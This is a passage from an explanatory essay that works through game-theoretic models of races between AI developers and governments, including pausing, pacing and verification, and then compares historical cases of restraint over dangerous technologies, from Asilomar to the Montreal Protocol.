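At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies said they would like to slow down if their rivals did too. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said "I would prefer that", but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote these remarks at the start of *Racing to Ruin*, which presents a mathematical model of such a race.

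In both of the two-laboratory games described earlier, each laboratory prefers joint restraint, worth 3, to a joint race, worth 1, so Amodei's preference fits either game. Hassabis's answer is more informative because he was asked what he would do if everyone else held back. In a prisoner's dilemma, his company would go ahead to get 5 instead of 3, so if he meant what he said, he was describing an assurance game.

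Later statements from the industry fit the same description. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement on pacing development. According to Fortune (2026), it asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask any company to do so. Such tools could be enough in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

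*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues the opposite, that racing is each developer's best choice whatever the others do. The paper is preliminary and written by a single consultant. Part of its evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands despite international talks on governing such weapons. But drones mostly endanger the other side, while a technology that could ruin its own developer gives that developer a selfish reason to hold back. The models below are attempts to work out when that reason is strong enough.

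### Cutting safety to stay ahead

The best-known early model is "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will turn out safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if a rival wins safely. The more the teams dislike one another, the lower that middle payoff is.

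Suppose the teams are such bitter enemies that each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and everyone knows the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the rival can win by choosing just under 0.5, and it prefers a near-even chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. The leader is secure only if it cuts its own safety to 0.3, because the rival would then have to give up all safety to overtake it. This leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams were less hostile and valued a rival's safe victory half as much as their own, the leader could stay secure with a safety level of 0.6.

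More rivals raise the danger because they shrink the leader's lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams, a sixth with five and an eleventh with ten. If the teams are bitter enemies, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five and 91% with ten.

Information about rivals can also raise the chance of disaster. If two such teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. A team that knows exactly how close its rival is knows how much safety it must give up to win. Without that knowledge, cutting safety makes any victory more dangerous and only somewhat improves the team's chance of winning.

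This result depends on the teams choosing only once. A team can use what it learns about a rival to cut safety, but it has no later chance to match the rival's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can respond to each other, which makes some kinds of information much more helpful.

### When would a selfish firm stop?

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop a technology at full speed until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, but it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk comes from advancing the frontier, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built.

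A firm should stop when the proportional gain from advancing falls to the disaster rate. Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of ending them. Continuing would multiply their expected value by 1.02 × 0.97, or about 0.99, so the firm should stop. If the chance of disaster were 1%, the multiplier would be about 1.01 and the firm should continue.

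The gain from advancing also depends on the rival. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race cannot go past the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if the rival stood still. At that point, further progress is not worth the risk to a firm racing alone, so if one firm stops, the other will too. Each firm knows this, and both are better off stopping together than carrying on, so neither goes further. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, provided each can see the others stop.

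There is also a minimum to how far the race goes, which is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The last firm to stop gets at least that far, because the model assumes that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to continue.

Even two fully informed and rational firms that stop by the ceiling may stop far too late for everyone else. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a growing market, and the disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of time. For one set of values from the paper, the floor is at 1.9 units of time and the ceiling at 3.5. The chance that disaster has struck is 44% by the floor and 78% by the ceiling. If being ahead did not increase a firm's market share, both firms would stop at 1.0, when the chance is 22%. These values are only illustrative.

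### Slow news and low trust

If one firm stops and its rival is slow to learn of it, the first firm loses ground while the rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. If both firms race forever, disaster is certain. But both stopping can also be an equilibrium, so a long delay does not make disaster inevitable.

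In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a continuing race would end in disaster after one unit of time on average, and racing for ever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. When news is fast enough, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Each would still like the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the ceiling while they wait. In the model, the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as news speeds up.

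Low trust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be what game theorists call a "crazy" type, one that never stops. If the firms think this is too likely, they race to ruin in every equilibrium, even if both are sensible. With more trust, stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria. With still more, a firm can gain by stopping first in the hope that its rival will follow. The chance that two sensible firms race for ever then falls as trust rises.

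Faster news can at first make matters worse. Two firms might agree to stop on the same day, but each could break the agreement by racing on until it had seen the other stop. If news is slow, waiting for that confirmation is expensive, because the danger continues in the meantime. Faster news makes waiting cheaper, so both firms may prefer to wait, and then neither stops. If news becomes faster still, it pays to stop first, because a sensible rival will respond quickly. With the values used for the previous example, a firm that sees about an 8% chance that its rival is sensible faces three situations:

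| Average delay before a stop becomes known | Possible outcomes for two sensible firms |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units of time | Both stop at once, or both race for ever |
| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 | Both race for ever |
| Less than about 0.6 | Stopping first can pay, so one may stop and the other follow once it hears |

Little trust is needed here because stopping together is worth about eight times as much as racing for ever. If the difference were smaller, the firms would need more trust, but half-measures would still be risky. A modest improvement in monitoring could undo an agreement to stop together without making news travel fast enough for either firm to gain by stopping first.

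### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time, because real companies can slow down without stopping for good and can speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh completed the paper in September 2026, after Amodei called for AI developers to pace the frontier.

The model includes a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. The threshold rises at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Neither firm faces a risk of disaster while both stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face that risk for as long as either remains above it, even during a pause. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping capability level with the threshold as it rises.

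Take two firms that start level with each other, exactly on the threshold. The model uses these quantities, with time in years:

- r, the rate at which the firms discount future profits, is 0.3.
- α (alpha) is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β (beta) is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The difference, α − β, is 0.2, so both firms' profits grow by about 20% a year when they race together.
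- g, the speed of the threshold as a fraction of top speed, is 0.5.
- The hazard is the rate of disaster whenever either firm is above the threshold. In this example it is constant. A hazard of 0.1 means a chance of disaster of just under 10% in a year.

If both firms pace, their profits grow at half the racing rate, or 0.1 a year, and there is no hazard. For each unit of current yearly profit, the future is worth

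1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) = 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 5.

If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year, but the hazard reduces the chance of surviving to enjoy them. The future is then worth

1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + hazard) = 1 ÷ (0.1 + hazard).

The two are equal when the hazard is 0.1, and joint pacing yields more above that. In general, the cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β).

This calculation compares what each firm gets when both behave the same way, so it doesn't show that they will pace whenever the hazard is above 0.1. Suppose that α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and the hazard is 0.2. Joint pacing is worth 5 to each firm and joint racing 3.3. But a firm that expects the other to race regardless gets 3.3 by racing too and only 1.8 by pacing alone. The more advanced firm determines the risk, so a firm that slows down from a tie loses its position without making anyone safer. Joint racing therefore remains an equilibrium, even though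 both firms would prefer joint pacing.

Racing at every opportunity is an equilibrium unless the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 here. Above that level, a firm with a small lead can gain by slowing to the threshold's speed, even if its rival never slows down. The firm loses half a unit of progress a year, which lowers its profit growth by 0.25, but it avoids a hazard greater than 0.25 until the rival catches up.

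The table shows the results for four levels of hazard. The last column, explained below, gives the longest time that firms can keep their progress hidden before an agreement to pace becomes unsustainable.

| Hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibria when progress is visible | Longest tolerable secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing only | None |
| 0.12 | 5 | 4.5 | Racing or pacing | About 8 months |
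| 0.20 | 5 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing | About 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing, but not racing at every opportunity | Any length |

At a hazard of 0.05, the firms race because racing makes both of them better off, even though the chance of disaster within ten years is 39%. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, not anyone else's losses. The conflict in this case is between the firms and the public, so an agreement among firms that care only about profit will not resolve it.

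Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that pace can then move faster. If the threshold rose at 0.75 of top speed instead of half, both cutoffs would fall by half, to 0.05 and 0.125. A hazard of 0.2 would then be high enough to prevent a permanent race.

Firms that are willing to pace at the threshold may refuse to pause once they have gone too far beyond it. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 and both firms are already well above the threshold. If they pause, they still face the hazard until safety research catches up, and their profits do not grow in the meantime. If catching up would take more than about 1.6 years, both do better by racing than by pausing.

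### Hidden progress

In the model so far, each firm can see exactly how advanced its rival is. Real AI companies can see the systems their rivals release, but not always the more capable ones those rivals are still using internally. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a system and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it.

A firm can now agree to pace, then race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. The rival may then race too, but it cannot undo the lead. In the example, when the hazard is 0.2, an agreement to pace can hold even if cheating would go undetected for 4.6 years, because both firms have a lot to lose from a race. At a hazard of 0.12 they have much less to lose, and cheating becomes worthwhile if it can stay secret for more than about eight months. Delayed detection weakened restraint in the repeated game between laboratories A and B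 for a similar reason.

Secrecy also makes it harder to escape a race. If firms see each other's progress with any delay, both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every level of hazard. Each firm expects the other to race, and neither can show in time that it has slowed down. This result uses a weaker definition of equilibrium than the results for visible progress.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator work inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues' model seems to suggest the opposite, but in that model teams use information only to decide how much safety to give up. An evaluator who reports a secret acceleration gives the rival company time to respond, which makes accelerating less attractive. The evaluator would have to see all the relevant work, and the rival would have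 to be ready to act on the evaluator's report.

### When would governments prefer a moratorium?

Governments don't mainly seek profit, and they may value winning a race far more than the income it brings. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all economically relevant tasks. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which would be ruinous for both. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly and without that risk.

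The answer depends mainly on C, the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. If C is 3, for example, losing control is three times as bad as a safe victory is good. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give the following thresholds for two evenly matched states:

| Situation | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, capability largely decides who wins | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
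| Winner takes all, the outcome is less predictable | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, capability largely decides | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other does. Above the higher threshold, each pauses whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, contrary to what many critics assume. Sharing the technology's benefits would help, since each state would have less reason to fear losing the race.

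A clear lead can make agreement harder. Take the first row of the table, where C is 2 and two equal states would both pause if each trusted the other. Suppose instead that one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. This leader has little need to take risks, and it pauses even if its rival races. But the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it races. Greater trust would not stop it, because it already knows that the leader will pause.

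The model shows that self-interest could lead competitors to a moratorium, but not that they are close to one. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the risk as serious, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. None of this evidence shows that any government cares more about avoiding the danger than about winning the race. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

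A voluntary pledge with a penalty for breaking it is an option between trusting a rival and prohibiting a technology. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a short race to dominate a market. They found that punishing all risky behaviour can do harm when some risks are worth taking. Letting developers choose whether to pledge, and punishing only those who broke their pledge, led to socially beneficial results across the scenarios they considered.

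In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two laboratories that had both signed a pledge to hold back would keep it if breaking it carried a guaranteed penalty of more than 2. But each laboratory would still do better if only its rival had signed. A pledge therefore works best if it binds each laboratory only once the other has signed too, so that a laboratory that refuses to sign faces a race instead of a restrained rival. Someone must also be able to detect a breach and impose the penalty, so this arrangement is closer to a contract than to an ordinary voluntary commitment.

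### More rivals and other motives

Most of these results concern two rivals. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also applies to larger groups, but only if every firm can see the others stop and knows they are rational. With more firms, it is more likely that at least one is hiding its progress or will never stop. An agreement between the two leaders could also give a third company time to catch up. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states to their model would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

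The Fudenberg and Koh models are too pessimistic in one respect, because they assume that firms care only about profit. As they point out, a firm that also cared about harm to the public would slow down at a lower hazard. But other motives can make a firm less willing to slow down. A company that considers its rivals reckless may think the safest outcome is to win the race itself, and it will then lose more by falling behind than its profits suggest. Two purely selfish firms may also not choose the safest agreement available. Fudenberg and Koh show that in some cases both firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the safety threshold than by pacing.

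Companies and governments are also made up of people with competing interests. A president facing an election may gain from a breakthrough this year even if the country would be better off waiting, and the same may be true of a chief executive who answers to investors. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such contests within a country can override its long-term interest.

### Rivals who disagree about the danger

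The assumption that matters most may be that rivals agree about the risk. In the pacing example, if firm A thinks the hazard is 0.2 and firm B thinks it is 0.05, A values joint pacing at 5 and joint racing at 3.3, so it wants an agreement. B also values joint pacing at 5 but values joint racing at 6.7, so it will race even if it is certain that A would pace. B's work then determines the risk, so A gains no safety by slowing down when the two are tied, and it races too. A will do this however dangerous it thinks the technology is.

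The less worried firm therefore determines how fast both firms go, much as the most optimistic person decides whether a hazardous discovery gets published. Better monitoring would not help, because it would only confirm to A that B is racing. A penalty could, but B's expected loss would have to be at least 1.7 times its current yearly profit. The alternative is to persuade B that the hazard is above 0.1. Shared testing and prompt accident reports could supply some of the evidence, but people with a stake in a project tend to judge evidence in their own favour, and B has a large stake.

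Disagreement about risk can also have the same effect as low trust, even when every firm is rational. In *Racing to Ruin*, a "crazy" firm never stops. A sensible firm won't stop either if it believes that the disaster rate will always stay below its proportional gain from advancing. A firm that suspects its rival believes this therefore has as much reason to keep racing as one that suspects its rival is crazy.

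In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also know exactly where the safety threshold lies. Nobody knows where it lies for AI, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation collapsed when players knew only a range for the threshold. Companies A and B might sincerely agree to stay within what safety research can handle and still disagree about what that is. If B places the limit higher than A does, A will think B is breaking the agreement while B believes it is keeping it, and A may start to race in response.

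## When have scientists, industries and states held back a dangerous technology?

In 1974 molecular biologists, like companies A and B, did not know where the safe limit was. They had just learned to make recombinant DNA, molecules that combine genetic material from different organisms, and they disagreed about how dangerous it was. They put off some of the experiments anyway, and researchers observed the pause. In 2018 a biologist broke a similar understanding about editing human embryos.

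Cases involving industries and states can also be paired this way, with one restraint that largely held and one that largely failed. The cases in each pair differ mostly in what the parties gave up, who could check on them and the consequences of a breach.

### A pause and a breach among biologists

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the resulting moratorium as voluntary and widely accepted.

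In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them American scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, describes them as excited by the discoveries and drugs the technique might produce, but terrified of creating a disease by accident. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier.

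No scientist is known to have broken the pause. Scientists gave up little, since it covered a narrow class of experiments for about seven months and they could expect to do the same work later. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their heads mostly knew one another. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but a scientist gains little from a discovery without publishing it, and publishing would have revealed the breach. Berg's letter set no penalty, but many scientists feared that Congress would step in if they did not act, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they might be liable for injuries.

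According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, a reference site on the history of biology, the conference led to guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1976. Laboratories that broke them risked losing their NIH funding. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene broke the guidelines by using a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the breach became public later that year.

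The informal agreement on heritable gene editing was weaker. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV.

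The medical benefit was small, because doctors could already prevent a father's HIV from reaching his child by washing the sperm. But a scientist who respected the summit's statement gave up the chance to be first, and because the statement set no end date, he could not tell himself that he was only waiting. Several scientists abroad knew of He's plans, and some advised him against them, but none made them public. Chinese investigators later concluded that he had forged his ethics approval. Chinese guidelines already forbade what he did but set no criminal penalty, so he could not have known in advance that the punishment would be so severe. In 2019 a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. The government later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

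He may also have believed he was within the limits. A 2017 report from the American national academies had accepted that heritable editing might be permissible under strict conditions, and He cited it in support of his work. Most of his colleagues thought he had fallen far short of those conditions.

The number of people able to break each understanding probably also mattered. If ten laboratories could do the forbidden experiments in 1974 and each was 99% likely to hold back for the whole pause, the chance that all ten would hold back is the 90% calculated earlier. By 2018 gene editing was cheap and common. If 500 teams could edit an embryo and each was 99.9% likely to refrain in any given year, the chance that all of them would refrain for three years is 22%. These numbers are invented, but they show how restraint could fail even if each team had become more reliable.

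### A request about bacteria that do not exist yet

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise one, and that the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might not affect it. They asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Adamala had worked towards mirror cells herself, so she was giving up part of her own research.

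As of 2026, the call not to create mirror bacteria is still a request, with no inspectors or agreed penalty to enforce it. It isn't yet evidence that such requests work, because the signatories thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so few people, if any, have had a real opportunity to ignore it.

In some ways this restraint should be easier to keep than the one on embryo editing. A mirror bacterium that escaped would threaten its maker along with everyone else. Building one would take large teams and years of funding, so funders would have a chance to notice and refuse. Companies also have less to gain, because chemists can already make many useful mirror molecules without a living cell.

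Researchers have found it harder to agree on where to stop. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, might make long-lasting drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. If scientists stop just short of making the cell, they keep most of the benefits but leave little work for anyone who later breaks the rule. Stopping earlier is safer but gives up more of the benefits, and more people will object.

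### Responsible Care

A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of self-regulation that all its members, later about 180 firms, had to join.

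King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether it worked. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but these governed what companies did and not how much they polluted. The pollution code required members to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much, so a company could comply by saving paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for making too little. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". (The association's hands were partly tied, because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.)

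King and Lenox used the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, counting a pound of arsenic as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. Large and well-known firms were more likely to be members of the programme, as one would expect of companies with a reputation to protect, but so were firms that polluted more than their peers. After the programme began, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members.

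This last result is uncertain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting, unmeasured differences between firms, but that test is weak because it can detect an effect of membership only in the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly than other firms. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even if Responsible Care had contributed nothing to it.

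Two economists later studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using a method designed to separate the programme's effect from differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in their sample fell by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of progress. This may have happened because, as King and Lenox had suggested, membership makes a careless firm look like a careful one, so the public puts less pressure on it.

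But the same economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents. Their main estimate was about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave 0.66 fewer, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods found a reduction. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A company therefore already has reason to follow advice on preventing accidents, but following advice on cutting emissions requires restraint.

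From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify its members. This partly tested King and Lenox's proposal that the programme might lack sanctions from "informed outsiders". *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either.

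Auditors may have made little difference because a company could pass by having the right procedures, even if it didn't pollute less, and a company that failed had little to fear. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 member plants undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollution has fallen by 6% since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, nobody can tell how much of that fall the programme caused.

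### The nuclear operators who graded one another

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979 put every American nuclear utility at risk of losing public permission to operate. By the end of that year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

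The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It reports that about 20 inspectors, many on loan from other utilities, spend two weeks at each site every two years. INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president meets privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and tells them how every site has done. An executive whose site gets a 4 must explain it at the meeting. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but at the time of the report INPO had given none since the late 1980s. The utilities' jointly owned insurer also sees the grades and charges more for sites that do badly.

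INPO cannot close a plant itself because it has no legal authority over the utilities, as noted in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Its strongest sanction is to suspend a member. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that it had never needed to do so, but that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can order a shutdown.

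The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO relied on the NRC. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began to report serious safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. They sent letters, held meetings and returned for more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy them. The NRC, prompted by INPO's concerns, ordered the plant to shut in 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure alone had failed to fix the problems in more than two years. But without INPO's inspectors, who knew how a good plant runs, the NRC might have acted later or accepted a worse plan.

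According to INPO's own figures, a typical reactor shut down automatically about six times a year in the early 1980s, and by 2007 most did not do so at all. Workers' collective exposure to radiation fell by a factor of seven over the same period. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every nuclear utility belonged to it and there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Part of what looks like restraint was in the utilities' financial interest, since they profited from running their plants better. The typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output in the early 1980s, and the median plant produced more than 91% by 2007.

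INPO had other advantages over Responsible Care. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that it had far fewer members and that government regulation reduced competition between them. A utility that paid for repairs was unlikely to lose customers to one that didn't. Chemical companies competed directly. They shared a reputation, but a trade association can protect that by improving the industry's image without improving its plants.

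The system has had serious failures too. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a watchdog group's report, quotes an NRC chief's 1987 complaint that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found extensive corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against radiation release. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant postpone the shutdown during which it would look for cracks, and neither the regulator nor INPO's inspectors had caught the problem in time. The public can't easily judge how often such failures happen, because INPO keeps its grades secret.

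Offshore oil allows an unusually direct comparison because many of the same companies drill in both American and European waters. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters. Other differences between the regions may have contributed, but the National Commission mostly blamed safety culture and regulation. The American regulator had based many of its rules on standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's chief lobbyist, and industry officials told the commission that these standards had fallen to a level almost any operator could meet. If companies were reliable or unreliable by nature, we would expect the death rates in the two regions to be closer.

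### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspection system. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the permanent members, which in 1975 included the Soviet Union, have a veto.

The United States gave up little by joining the treaty. President Nixon had ended its offensive programme in 1969, when his advisers saw limited military use for biological weapons in a country that had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and signed it, but secretly expanded its own programme. While scientists at Asilomar were discussing how to handle recombinant DNA safely, Soviet planners were setting up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes, partly to make weapons with the new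 techniques. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, which American officials doubted but could not disprove. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

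The defection came 14 years after the treaty began. In the repeated game between laboratories A and B, a violation that stays hidden for that long is worth committing unless a party values next year's payoff at more than 95% of this year's, and few governments are that patient. Even after the defection, the treaty prescribed no punishment.

The Soviet leaders' motives may not have been purely aggressive. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If their superiors believed the same, the two countries may have been in an assurance game in which one side really had stopped but had no way to prove it. Inspections would then have been useful for reassurance as well as for catching cheats. But they would have been hard to design, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. Negotiators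 spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought the inspections would miss violations while exposing commercial secrets.

### A treaty with trade measures

Governments had much better prospects with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A country that kept using them saved money while everyone shared the damage, so this looks like a global social dilemma.

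Cutting CFCs may not have required the United States to act against its own interest. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. The estimated benefits, mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, were about $1.4 trillion even if no other country followed, and $3.6 trillion if the others complied. It also helped that chemical companies were already developing substitutes, which some of them expected to sell.

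Poorer countries had less to gain and would have found the change harder to pay for. The protocol gave them an extra ten years, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer countries covered the agreed additional costs of the change. Members also stopped trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these trade measures changed countries' incentives.

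Suppose that a country saves 5 units by staying outside the treaty but loses 0.1 units in trade for each country inside. It is better off staying out while the treaty has fewer than 50 members, and joining once it has more. If every country is in this position, nobody joining and everybody joining are both stable, as in an assurance game, so the treaty has to get past 50 members. The protocol came into force only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so early members did not risk being bound by a treaty that few others had joined. Barrett thinks the threat of trade restrictions was credible because the members had their own reason to impose them. Without them, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

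Large-scale cheating can also be detected. CFCs mix into the atmosphere and stay there for decades, so scientists can measure total emissions without entering a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2013, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again. The monitoring is imperfect, since this violation took years to notice and the first evidence did not identify the culprit. But the factories' owners could not have hidden their emissions for good, which is what Soviet officials had hoped to do with their laboratories.

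Other conditions besides the trade measures also helped. Restraint cost the leading countries little, substitutes arrived quickly, and violators could be detected by their emissions. If any one of these conditions had been missing, the same penalties might have achieved less.

### Technologies that nobody remembers

Famous cases make restraint look rarer than it is. Dangerous technologies that engineers built left more evidence, such as factories and casualties, than those they rejected early on, which may have left only a memo.

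Other errors work in the opposite direction and overstate restraint. Some technologies go unbuilt because they are not worth building, which takes no restraint. Some apparent restraint is also an illusion. In 1985 the Soviet Union was secretly running a biological weapons program, though an observer could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a modest success. The consensus on embryo editing looked sound in 2017, a year before He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

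To see how large the errors can be, suppose that inventors consider 100 dangerous technologies, build 60 and abandon 40. Half of the abandoned ones are worthless, and historians have heard of only 10 of the 40.

| Way of counting | Abandoned | Considered | Share abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies historians know of | 10 | 70 | 14% |
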